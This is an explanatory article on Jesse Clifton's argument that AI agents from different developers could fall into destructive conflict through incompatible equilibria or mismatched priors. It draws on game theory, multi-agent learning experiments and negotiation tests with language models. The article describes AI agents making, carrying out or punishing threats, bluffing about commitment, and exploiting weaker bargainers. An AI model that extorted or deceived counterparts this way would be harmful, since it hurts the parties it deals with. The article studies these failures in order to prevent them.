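# Equilibrium and prior selection problems: Jesse Clifton's argument about conflict between AI systems

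## The argument, its origin and the model it uses

The equilibrium selection problem and the prior selection problem are two ways in which AI systems from different developers could end up in a destructive conflict that none of the developers wanted. Jesse Clifton described both in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, posted on 2 April 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. "Multipolar" describes a world in which several actors deploy powerful AI systems and none dominates. Clifton argues that in such a world, making each system do exactly what its developer wants is not enough to prevent these conflicts. Two systems may follow rules for sharing gains that are each sensible but incompatible. They may also start from different beliefs about each other, so that one makes a threat it expects to work while the other thinks it is bluffing.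 Tests of either system alone can miss these problems because they arise from the combination of the two. Clifton concludes that developers need to coordinate on how their systems bargain and form beliefs about each other, as well as on the safety of each individual system.

### Why conflict between AI systems worried CLR

Clifton wrote the post at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that he later led as executive director until January 2025. CLR works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. When it introduced its research agenda in December 2019, CLR identified conflict, and strategic threats in particular, as one of the most important sources of these risks. The worry is that someone could try to extort an actor that cares about suffering by threatening to cause it, and that a powerful AI system could carry out the threat on a very large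 scale.

Clifton's agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, came out in instalments from that December and as a single document in January 2020. It concerns AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton expected failed bargains to cause greater losses as the parties became more powerful. He also expected AI systems to differ from human negotiators in their ability to make binding commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model one another.

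Conflict between capable agents is puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides could have kept. Clifton illustrates this with a case from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory that they cannot divide. If the territory is worth 100 to each, the first country would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, then fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they instead run a simulated war with the same odds and give the territory to the winner, the first country can expect 60 and the second 40, because neither suffers the damage. This works only if both countries accept that the probability is 0.6 and the loser of the simulation gives up the territory rather than fighting for it.

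In March 2021 Clifton wrote an overview of this work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, with five things that can wreck a bargain of this kind:

- uncertainty about how determined the other side is or how likely it is to win a fight, made worse by each side's motive to misrepresent these things;
- inability to commit credibly to an agreement, as when a state attacks a rising rival because it cannot trust the rival to keep today's terms once it is stronger;
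- noisy observation, so that one agent punishes another for a betrayal that never happened;
- incompatible commitments, where each side has bound itself to a demand and no outcome satisfies both;
- agents that have no motive to look for a mutually beneficial agreement, or that want to harm others for its own sake.

Clifton regards a missing motive to agree, or a wish to do harm, as a possible failure of alignment. The other causes on the list can bring even perfectly loyal agents into conflict, much as they have human states. The 2020 post develops two of the five causes. The equilibrium selection problem is a case of incompatible commitments, and the prior selection problem is a case of mistaken beliefs about the other side. In the second problem, the agents begin with different priors, or starting probabilities for what the other wants, knows or can do.

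People who don't focus on s-risks also have reason to take this seriously, because conflict between powerful systems could threaten human survival or waste enormous resources. Clifton makes this point in the overview, though he concedes that the case for working on such conflict is clearest for people who give priority to preventing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page still describes the agenda as an influence on current priorities, especially on "safe Pareto improvements", the subject of one of CLR's two agendas in 2026.

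### Equilibrium, Pareto-optimality and welfare

The argument needs three terms from game theory, and a dinner is enough to introduce them. Ana and Ben want to eat together but cannot reach each other by phone. Each has to choose the Thai restaurant, the Italian restaurant or an evening at home. Going out and finding nobody there is worth 0. Staying at home is worth 1, whatever the other does. If they make the same choice, their payoffs are these:

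| Both choose | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worse-off friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Italian | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Home | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Every row of the table is a Nash equilibrium, including the evening at home, since if Ben stays in, Ana gets 1 by staying in and 0 by going out alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if any change that helps one party hurts another. Both restaurants are Pareto-optimal, but the evening at home is not, because either restaurant would suit both friends better. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another possible outcome.

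A welfare function is a rule that scores outcomes for all parties together. The Thai restaurant scores higher if the rule adds up the payoffs, and the Italian one scores higher if it counts only the worse-off friend's payoff. Both rules are defensible. Game theorists call a game a bargaining problem when, as here, it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the parties rank differently.

Suppose Ana goes to the Thai restaurant and Ben to the Italian one. Each has played their part in a different equilibrium, and both get 0, which is worse than staying at home. This is a simple example of incompatible commitments. Uncertainty about resolve, weak commitment and noisy observation, which are also causes of conflict in Clifton's overview, can each produce fights between players who are in equilibrium with each other. Ana and Ben are not in equilibrium with each other, so a theory that starts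 by assuming an equilibrium doesn't cover their case.

### The learning game

Clifton's model, which he calls the learning game, applies these ideas to developers. Its players are principals, meaning the developers or other actors who build AI agents and deploy them to act on their behalf. Each principal's move is to choose an entire agent.

In the model, n principals deploy their agents at the same time, and the agents act for them from then on. Principal i has a reward function rᵢ, which measures how good each state of the world is for that principal. Its agent is a learning algorithm σᵢ, a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on its history of observations.

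Clifton sketches one such algorithm. At every time step, the agent uses its observations so far to estimate a model of the world, which may include models of the other agents. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward under that model. A discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. The agent takes the action given by this policy, observes the result and repeats the process with a better estimate.

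Write σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) for the whole line-up of algorithms. The payoff to principal i is Vᵢ(σ), the long-run reward it can expect when exactly these algorithms run side by side. The formula contains all of σ because no algorithm has a value on its own. An agent that does splendidly against one counterpart may do terribly against another. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, which means that for every principal i and every alternative algorithm σᵢ′

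Vᵢ(σ) ≥ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the algorithms of all the other principals. Given what the others have deployed, no principal would have done better with a different design.

The idea goes back to *Efficient learning equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientists Brafman and Tennenholtz. Game theorists had mostly asked whether players who all learn by some simple rule end up in equilibrium. That makes sense for people, who are all built alike. Brafman and Tennenholtz saw no reason to expect rival designers of artificial agents to pick the same learning rule, so they treated the designer's choice of a rule as a move in a game. Their definition is stricter than Clifton's. It requires the algorithms to be best replies to each other in every game of a given class, because the designers do not know beforehand which game their agents will face.

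They proved that such algorithms exist for repeated games in which each player can see the other's actions and payoffs. In their construction, the two agents first learn the payoffs by trying every combination of actions, which takes k × k rounds if each has k actions. The agents then compute a Nash equilibrium of the game and play it, and each will punish the other for deviating. This works if both agents compute the *same* equilibrium. Someone who writes both algorithms can easily ensure that, but if two companies write them without discussing the matter, their agents may compute different equilibria, which is how the equilibrium selection problem arises.

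The model also assumes that rᵢ perfectly captures what principal i values, which looks very optimistic. Clifton makes this assumption to separate coordination problems from alignment problems. Faulty goals would be an obvious possible cause of conflict between agents. Under this assumption, any conflict must instead result from how the agents' designs fit together, so aligning each agent better with its own principal would not remove it.

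Simultaneous deployment is a cruder simplification, and CLR has since moved away from it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which Anthony DiGiovanni of CLR published in June 2026, lets agents commit themselves step by step and decide at each step how much to learn about the other side. It also does not assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni explains why in *Taboo "equilibrium"*. If Bob looks at Alice's commitments before making his own, Alice can expect him to give way, so she has an incentive to demand more. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking, and then nothing ensures that his demands are compatible with hers.

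This is a good objection to using equilibrium to predict what AI bargainers will do. It is a weaker objection to Clifton's post, where equilibrium is mainly a target for principals who can talk before they deploy anything. But the post depends heavily on that conversation taking place.

### The two guarantees

Clifton would like to be able to promise two things about the agents that principals deploy. The payoffs should be optimal according to an appropriate welfare function w, and the agents should be in equilibrium. For w he suggests the sum of the principals' payoffs, w(σ) = V₁(σ) + … + Vₙ(σ), or the Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' gains and so counts heavily against leaving anyone with almost nothing. (At dinner, with the evening at home as the starting point, the Thai restaurant scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the Italian one 2 × 3 = 6.)

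All the principals could accept a welfare-optimal outcome as fair. If the agents they agree to deploy are also in equilibrium, the agreement needs no outside enforcement, because a principal that believes the others will deploy the agents they promised has no reason to deploy a different one.

The choice of agents that maximizes total welfare may not be an equilibrium. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, also treat the design of agents as a game between the people who deploy them. In their example, two parties send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. Total welfare is highest, at 8.47, when both use cheap models without the tool. The first party then gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. But if the second party adds the tool, its own payoff rises by 0.05 and the first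 party's falls by 0.72, leaving both with 3.90. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium.

In the learning game, unlike in this one-off choice of designs, Clifton's agents interact over a long time. The principals can therefore agree on algorithms that maximise w and punish any agent caught departing from the plan. A punishment larger than 0.05 would keep the tool switched off.

Clifton does not think the full guarantees are realistic, so he offers two weaker ones. The first is that, at each time step, the agents are in a welfare-optimal equilibrium *according to their own models of the world*. Those models may be wrong, so the agents' behavior may be neither optimal nor in equilibrium under the true payoffs. The second requires this only when the stakes are high enough, which gives up much everyday efficiency but keeps the protection that matters most for avoiding catastrophe. Both versions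 require the agents' models of each other to be compatible, and they may not be if the agents have private information and different priors.

Agreement among the principals on w would help, but it would not leave only engineering problems. Each principal would still care about its own Vᵢ and would defect if doing so increased it. The agreement also would not settle what the agents should believe about each other. Even if the agents are loyal and there are no secrets, several different combinations of algorithms can be optimal under the same w.

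Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate this last difficulty with a second example. Two parties each choose a format in which their negotiating agents will communicate, either free-form language or a structured protocol. If both choose language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the protocol, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If their choices differ, each gets −2. Matching on either format is therefore an equilibrium, with a total welfare of 8. Suppose the parties have agreed to maximise total welfare, but the first builds an agent for language and the second builds one for the protocol. Each design belongs to a welfare-optimal equilibrium, but because the formats don't match, total welfare is −4.

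Randomising does not help the parties. The game has one more equilibrium, in which each party picks its own favourite format with probability 7/12. Their choices then differ slightly more than half the time, and each party's expected payoff is 11/12, less than a third of the 3 it would get by accepting the other's favourite.

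## How separately trained agents can follow incompatible equilibria

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, two parties each chose once between two message formats and had to match. Agents that deal with each other for years can fail to coordinate in far more ways, because each action can depend on everything that happened before. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also creates an enormous number of equilibria.

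### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is a family of results about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Each player has a highest payoff that it can guarantee itself in a round, whatever the other does. If a schedule of actions gives both players more than this on average, and they care enough about the future, some Nash equilibrium produces exactly those averages.

Each player follows the schedule as long as the other does. If one departs, the other holds it to its guaranteed payoff for many rounds. A player may gain from departing for one round, but it loses more during the punishment, so neither player wants to depart.

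This works for almost any schedule, including very lopsided ones. Proving that an agent plays an equilibrium strategy therefore shows very little about how it will do against another developer's agent.

### Several fair ways to play Chicken

Clifton's example is Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each can swerve (C) or drive on (D). Each wants to drive on while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. In his version, the payoffs are unequal. If player 1 swerves and player 2 drives on (C,D), they get −1.5 and 2 respectively. If the roles are reversed (D,C), they get 5 and −1. By always swerving, player 1 can guarantee itself at least −1.5 and player 2 at least −1.

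Suppose the players use only these two outcomes, and player 1 drives on in a share p of the rounds. Their average payoffs are

V₁ = −1.5 + 6.5p and V₂ = 2 − 3p.

What p should be depends on the welfare function:

| Rule | Schedule | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | always (D,C) | 5 | −1 |
| Largest product of gains | alternate | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Equal payoffs | twelve (C,D) to seven (D,C) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

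The sum of the payoffs is 0.5 + 3.5p, which is largest when player 1 always drives on (p = 1). Player 2 then gets only what it could have guaranteed itself. The Nash welfare, measured from the guaranteed payoffs, is 6.5p × 3(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1/2. The payoffs are equal when p = 7/19.

Equality is ambiguous because the players could equalize either their payoffs or their gains over their guaranteed payoffs. Equalizing gains requires thirteen plays of (C,D) for every six of (D,C). Clifton also notes that player 2 might demand more because it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it.

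Suppose one developer builds player 1 to alternate and another builds player 2 to follow the twelve-to-seven schedule. Each has picked the one of these two schedules that favors its own player. Player 1 drives on in half the rounds and player 2 in 12/19 of them. If the schedules are uncorrelated, they crash in 1/2 × 12/19 = 6/19 of the rounds, or nearly a third. If player 1 instead follows the sum rule and always drives on, they crash in 12/19 of the rounds.

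Those figures leave out punishment. Each agent sees the other departing from the schedule, and its strategy punishes such departures. In Chicken, an agent limits the other's payoff by driving on. If both agents punish forever, they will crash in every round from then on, even though each is following its half of an equilibrium.

Clifton warns that the same could happen if two teams each train a population of agents until it settles on a stable and reasonably fair way of playing, and agents from the two populations then meet.

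Some equilibria also do less damage than others when players fail to coordinate on the same one. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares 128 equilibria of a game used to rate language models. Many are risky because they depend on everyone choosing the same one, while the equilibrium that the paper's own procedure selects does the least damage. A developer that cannot talk to its rivals could at least look for an equilibrium like that.

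### Training agents with different ideas of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Clifton, tested the problem on agents that learn by trial and error. They used "normative disagreement" to mean a mismatch between agents trained on different, individually reasonable welfare functions, and expected it to cause harm in asymmetric bargaining problems.

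Their simplest case is a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, they get 4 and 1; if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each; if they differ, they get nothing. Bach has the larger sum, and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Choosing by a coin toss that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the largest product of the two payoffs. Reasonable people can disagree about which outcome is best because the payoffs are asymmetric. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial welfare function would accept the coin toss.

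The researchers compared this game with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They also used two games on a grid. In the Coin Game, each player has its own colour of coin. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes one of its coins, so the obvious way to cooperate is to leave the other's coins alone. The asymmetric version has one coin that the players can only take together and another that a single player can take alone. Always taking the joint coin maximises the players' total payoff but favours one of them. A rule that also takes inequality into account lets the other player sometimes take the solo coin.

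The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) adjusts an agent's policy while accounting for how the adjustment will affect what the other agent learns. It has no specified welfare function. The other algorithm, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy that it switches to when it detects a defection. The welfare functions used for amTFT were the sum of payoffs and an inequality-averse function, which subtracts a penalty when rewards are unequal.

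They then tested the agents in self-play, with partners that had trained together, and in cross-play, with partners that had trained separately. A score of 1 means that a pair did as well as possible by at least one of the welfare functions used, and 0 means that cooperation failed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents generally cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the asymmetric games, cross-play scores dipped slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and fell sharply when they had different ones. In Bach or Stravinsky, agents from separate runs of LOLA settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes and then failed to coordinate with each other, so developers could not ensure coordination just by using the same algorithm.

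For amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues give the cross-play scores. The rows show the welfare functions available to the agent in one role, and the columns those available to the agent in the other:

| | Sum | Inequality-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different welfare functions produced a score of 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which. The game's design suggests that the agents fight when the player who gains less from the joint coin thinks it may sometimes take the solo coin, but its partner treats this as defection. If the welfare functions are swapped, that player would not claim the solo coin, even though its partner would tolerate it. In the Chicken schedules, crashes are likewise most frequent when each side follows the rule that favours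 itself, which its developer would presumably be inclined to choose.

These experiments show that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it would. The researchers discarded some runs, including those in which agents trained to maximise the sum in Bach or Stravinsky learned the egalitarian outcome instead. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA mostly produced egalitarian agents, so the supposedly different welfare functions barely differed and caused little extra failure. Every agent also knew its partner's rewards, which makes coordination easier than it would be between rival companies.

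### Flexible agents and how to exploit them

The amTFT agents failed differently in the two games. In Bach or Stravinsky, they did not treat a partner with a different welfare function as a defector, but they had no other way to respond, so the mismatch continued. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they mistook some fair-minded behavior for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues therefore built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can switch between rules for cooperating. Each agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different one, it draws again from its own set. It punishes only behavior that it still classifies as defection after this check. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no welfare function in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, giving the second agent both welfare functions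 raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69.

The trouble is that an agent willing to accept either rule will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The Bach or Stravinsky payoffs show what this does to developers' incentives. Suppose a stubborn agent accepts only its principal's favourite outcome, while a flexible agent accepts both and redraws at random until the two match. Ignoring the few rounds lost to redrawing, the payoffs are:

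| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The developers are again playing Chicken, since each wants to be stubborn if the other is flexible, and flexible if the other is stubborn. Norm-adaptiveness moves the bargaining problem from how the agents act to how accommodating developers make them. This still helps, because a developer whose agent would otherwise get nothing has a good reason to add a second acceptable rule.

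No design removes the trade-off entirely. Suppose two agents follow their halves of two different equilibria. Neither can do better than it would in whichever of the two equilibria is worse for it. If player 2 did better than that by playing its half of the second equilibrium against player 1's half of the first, it would have a reason to leave the first equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to player 1. In Clifton's Chicken, an alternating player 1 and a twelve-to-seven player 2 can therefore expect at most 0.89 and 0.5 respectively, even if their designers prevent every avoidable crash. To beat this limit against a range of partners, an agent must stop playing an equilibrium strategy, which lets some opponent exploit it.

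### Language models from different developers

Language models can talk to each other and have learned from much the same human writing about fairness, which could help them avoid the failures seen in the 2021 experiments. If Clifton is right, pairs of models from different developers will fail to agree, or waste much of what they could have shared, more often than pairs from the same developer. If the mixed pairs only divide the gains differently, that is a separate problem from the one Clifton describes, though it still matters to the side that loses out.

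The largest direct comparison is Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). A buyer who privately knows whether demand is high or low bargains with a seller over a quantity and a payment. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, can send messages, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with each model in both roles. Every negotiation ended in agreement. The three models also always agreed with copies of themselves, and nearly all the failures to agree in self-play involved weaker models.

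In mixed pairs, the main change was in how the buyer and seller split the gains. Swapping which model bought and which sold moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Gemini took 79% of the gains when it bought from Qwen, while Qwen took 61% when it bought from Gemini. This looks more like one model exploiting a soft bargainer than a clash of norms.

Mixed pairs did waste a little more in some cases. Qwen captured 98.7% of the possible gains when it sold to a copy of itself, but 94.0% when it sold to Gemini and 91.9% when it sold to GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu attribute the loss to Qwen's weakness as a seller, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen was also the seller in self-play. The loss came almost entirely from poorly chosen contract terms, and it was much smaller than the drop to 0.12 in the Coin Game.

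Newer models show no advantage from familiarity either. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), the model Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 as a seller against itself and 0.513 against another frontier model, Terra. Terra scored 0.503 against itself and 0.504 against Sonnet 5.

The one contrary sign comes from *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), in which models haggled over products in markets that allowed deception and let either side walk away. Deals were generally more common within a model family than across families, with GPT-4o mini as an exception. The study used older models, of the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

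One reason mixed pairs get along so well is that they make modest demands. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, yet in bargaining between different models the average demands were between 32% and 51% of the total. Two demands in that range are almost always compatible. However, only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other. Bargaining also has an obvious point of agreement in the even split, while no schedule in Clifton's Chicken is similarly obvious.

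Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, also found that language models conceded readily. Players traded coloured chips in groups of only humans, only language models or only programs built to maximise their own expected gain. The language models made generous offers that others usually accepted. The programs made greedier offers and met more rejections, but still earned the most. If developers train negotiators to win more for their principals, they may train away some of the generosity that now helps mixed pairs reach agreement. A rejection in this game only wasted a turn, but it could do far more harm elsewhere.

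Another reason may be accidental conventions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open models play a version of Bach or Stravinsky for 50 rounds without communicating. In eleven of the twelve mixed pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that favoured the first player, whichever model had that role. That outcome was also the first option in the prompt, so the models may have been choosing whatever came first. Agents from two companies could not count on being given the same options in the same order. When models played against copies of themselves and could reason before acting, the second player began to press for its own favourite and coordination got worse.

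Coordinating in Chicken was harder, even when the players could talk. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, found that copies of Google's Gemma 3 discussed sensibly who should swerve but often failed to follow through. Coordination became reliable only when another fine-tuned model added instructions to the players' prompts. Players from separate training runs could then coordinate too, but they had the same objective, the same added instructions and two rounds of messages. This shared setup amounts to the coordination between developers that Clifton recommends.

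The punishment in Clifton's scenario is easier to find in current models than the rest of it. In Affonso's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. If models like these mistook an action that another agent considered fair for a defection, they would probably be slow to resume cooperating.

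No experiment has yet shown capable language models from different developers falling into the kind of conflict Clifton describes, but none has tested them in the conditions where it would be most likely. Liang and Xu's negotiators could revise their offers for ten rounds, had no way to threaten each other and had not been trained to insist on rival principles. They also did not have to form their own starting beliefs about each other, because the prompts supplied the payoff formulas, both sides' patience and the seller's 50% probability that demand was high.

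## How different starting beliefs can cause a threat to be carried out

Like Liang and Xu, game theorists usually give the players in their models the probabilities they need. Clifton's prior selection problem concerns agents that must supply their own probabilities, which their developers never compared.

### Private information and the common prior

Private information is anything relevant that one player knows and another doesn't, such as how much the first player values a deal or whether it has committed to carrying out a threat. Theorists represent it by giving each player i a type, τᵢ. A strategy sᵢ is a rule for what player i does given each type it might have. The players share a prior P, which assigns a probability to every combination of types, and each player updates P when it learns its own type.

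A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no type of any player would gain by acting differently. For every player i, every type τᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ′,

Σ P(τ₋ᵢ | τᵢ) Vᵢ(sᵢ(τᵢ), s₋ᵢ(τ₋ᵢ)) ≥ Σ P(τ₋ᵢ | τᵢ) Vᵢ(aᵢ′, s₋ᵢ(τ₋ᵢ)),

where the sums run over all the types that the other players might have. The same P appears in every player's condition. This is the common-prior assumption, and it means that players can disagree only because they have seen different things.

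Clifton accepts that the common prior assumption may be useful in economics, but he sees no reason to expect it to hold for AI agents from different developers. An agent's "beliefs" may be some complicated property of a neural network, and many different priors are reasonable. The agents may not know each other's priors. They might also disagree about more than probabilities. For instance, if they disagree about which actions are available, they are modelling different games.

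An AI system needs a prior before it can update its beliefs on evidence. A developer influences that prior by picking the system's architecture and training data, even if unintentionally.

Agents that start with different priors may still disagree after talking. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must assign the same probability to an event if they have a common prior and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge between them. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch told the podcast AXRP (2020) that the common prior seems "extremely unrealistic for the real world". Aumann's theorem doesn't resolve Clifton's worry, because he doubts that the agents will have a common prior.

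### A threat that the Target thinks is a bluff

In Clifton's example, an agent called Threatener demands resources from an agent called Target and says it will do something terrible if Target refuses. Threatener is either a Commitment type, which can bind itself to carry out the threat, or a Non-Commitment type, which can only bluff. Two probabilities matter:

- p_Ta is the probability that Target gives to Threatener being a Commitment type.
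- p_Th is Threatener's estimate of p_Ta.

Threatener knows its own type, so p_Th is purely a guess about what Target believes.

Let V(give in) be Target's payoff if it hands over the resources and V(carried out) its payoff if Threatener carries out the threat. Calling a bluff costs nothing. Target then expects p_Ta × V(carried out) from refusing, so it gives in only if

V(give in) > p_Ta × V(carried out).

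A Commitment type commits itself only if it expects Target to give in. It runs the same test with its own estimate:

V(give in) > p_Th × V(carried out).

Both payoffs are negative, so dividing by V(carried out) reverses the inequalities. Target gives in when p_Ta is above the ratio V(give in)/V(carried out), and Threatener commits when p_Th is above it. Threatener therefore makes the threat, Target refuses and the disaster happens when

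p_Th > V(give in)/V(carried out) > p_Ta.

Suppose giving in costs Target 10 and the threatened act would cost it 100. The ratio is −10/−100 = 0.1. If p_Th = 0.3, Threatener thinks Target expects to lose 30 by refusing and will prefer to lose 10. But if p_Ta = 0.05, Target expects to lose only 5 by refusing, so it refuses. These are the possible outcomes when Threatener is a Commitment type:

| p_Th | p_Ta | Outcome | Target's payoff |
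|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Threat made, refused and carried out | −100 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Threat made, Target gives in | −10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No threat | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | No threat, though it would have worked | 0 |

With either number as the common prior, Threatener predicts Target's response correctly and never has to carry out the threat. Target avoids the worst outcome but can still be extorted. It loses 10 if the common prior is 0.3 and nothing if it is 0.05. Both agents want to avoid the first row, but they prefer different common priors.

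The size of the disagreement matters less than whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of Target's threshold for giving in. Estimates of 0.11 and 0.09 lead to disaster, while 0.9 and 0.2 do not, because Target gives in at both 0.9 and 0.2. The calculation also requires bluffers to make the same threat as Commitment types. If only Commitment types made it, Target would know the threat was real.

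The disagreement leads to the threat being carried out only because it is hidden. If Threatener learned that Target's probability was 0.05, it would expect a refusal and would not commit, however wrong it thought Target was. Clifton compares such cases to misperception between states. Target can't fix the problem by announcing its probability, because a Target that feared the threat would also say 0.05.

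### Why more data may not remove the disagreement

Agents that start with different beliefs often come to agree as they see more evidence. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (February 2021) describes a case in which they never do. A model is unidentifiable when other models predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of data from that setting can distinguish them.

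Clifton's example is the ultimatum game. A Proposer offers a Responder a share s of a pot of money. If the Responder accepts, they divide the pot that way; if it rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject small offers, perhaps because they dislike unfairness in itself or want a reputation for toughness in case they play again.

In the model, an offer below 0.4 is unfair. Accepting it gives the Responder s − F, where F measures its dislike of unfairness. Rejecting it gives I, the future benefit that the Responder expects from looking tough. It therefore accepts an unfair offer only if s is greater than F + I. Consider two possible descriptions of the Responder:

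| Model | F | I | Accepts in ordinary games | Accepts if there is no future play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | above 0.20 | above 0.15 |
| Reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | above 0.20 | above 0.05 |

The Proposer can watch the Responder play a million ordinary games without learning which model is right, since only the sum F + I affects what it sees. It ends with the same probabilities it started with. The two then play a game that both know is the last. Reputation no longer matters in that game, so the models predict different responses.

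Suppose that the fairness model is true but the Proposer gave the reputation model a prior of 0.9. Under both models, the Responder would accept an offer just above 0.15, which leaves the Proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves the Proposer with about 0.95 if the reputation model is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The Proposer therefore makes the lower offer, the Responder rejects it and both get nothing. With a prior of 0.5, the lower offer would have had an expected payoff of only about 0.475, and the Proposer would have made the higher offer.

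Clifton admits that he tilted the example towards a bad outcome, and he tilted it considerably. The lower offer looks better only if the Proposer's prior on the reputation model is above roughly 0.895, so 0.9 is barely enough. The Proposer is risking a sure 0.85 for an expected gain of 0.005, and a slightly more cautious Proposer would have reached a deal. Still, the example shows that an agent can reason flawlessly from unlimited data and make a disastrous offer because of its prior.

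The Proposer could distinguish between the models with evidence from another setting, such as games that are certain not to affect the Responder's reputation. But an agent that knows its opponents are studying it has a reason to act tough there too. Clifton regards such deliberate concealment as one reason why identifiability is worse among strategic agents. Another is that they have many models to consider, because each agent's behaviour depends on its model of the others, including their models of it. The threat example has the same difficulty, because if every earlier target gave in, Threatener's record contains no evidence about whether it would have carried out its threats.

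Clifton suggests giving agents better priors about one another and enabling them to reason over many models that fit the data equally well. Of these, only better priors would have helped this Proposer, because it already weighed every model it had. In his overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he cites the fact that different models can fit the same data as a reason to expect dangerous differences in belief even between highly intelligent agents.

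### Beliefs about beliefs

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, raised a more basic difficulty in the comments on Clifton's 2020 post. He argued that an agent with a well-specified Bayesian belief about its partner would not face these selection problems, but that two agents cannot both have one. A's belief about B would have to cover B's belief about A, and so include a belief about A itself, which Shah thought was impossible.

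Michael Dennis, another commenter, described the usual way to avoid the regress. Each agent assigns probabilities to the same set of possible worlds, and each world includes every agent's memories and the state of everything else. What A thinks B believes then follows from the probabilities A assigns to worlds in which B has different memories. Clifton replied that game theory normally stops the regress with a common prior, and that choosing this prior is the prior selection problem.

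Clifton's reply overstates the need for a common prior. As Dennis pointed out, agents with *different* priors can have well-defined beliefs about each other, to any depth, provided that they agree on what is possible. A common prior simplifies this hierarchy of beliefs by making much of it redundant.

Dennis's construction helps Clifton's argument because it allows for a Threatener with a definite but mistaken belief about Target's belief, which the threat example needs. It does not cover agents that disagree about what is possible, which Clifton thinks could also happen. Shah left the regress out of the published newsletter but kept a different criticism, that the underlying problem is not knowing who your partner is, and that priors and equilibria are a less useful way to describe it.

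### Fixing a credence from shared data

If the agents' differing probabilities cause threats to be carried out, their developers could agree on how to set them. In the most ambitious version, the developers design both agents to derive the same probability from the evidence both have seen. Threatener then commits only when Target, using that probability, would give in.

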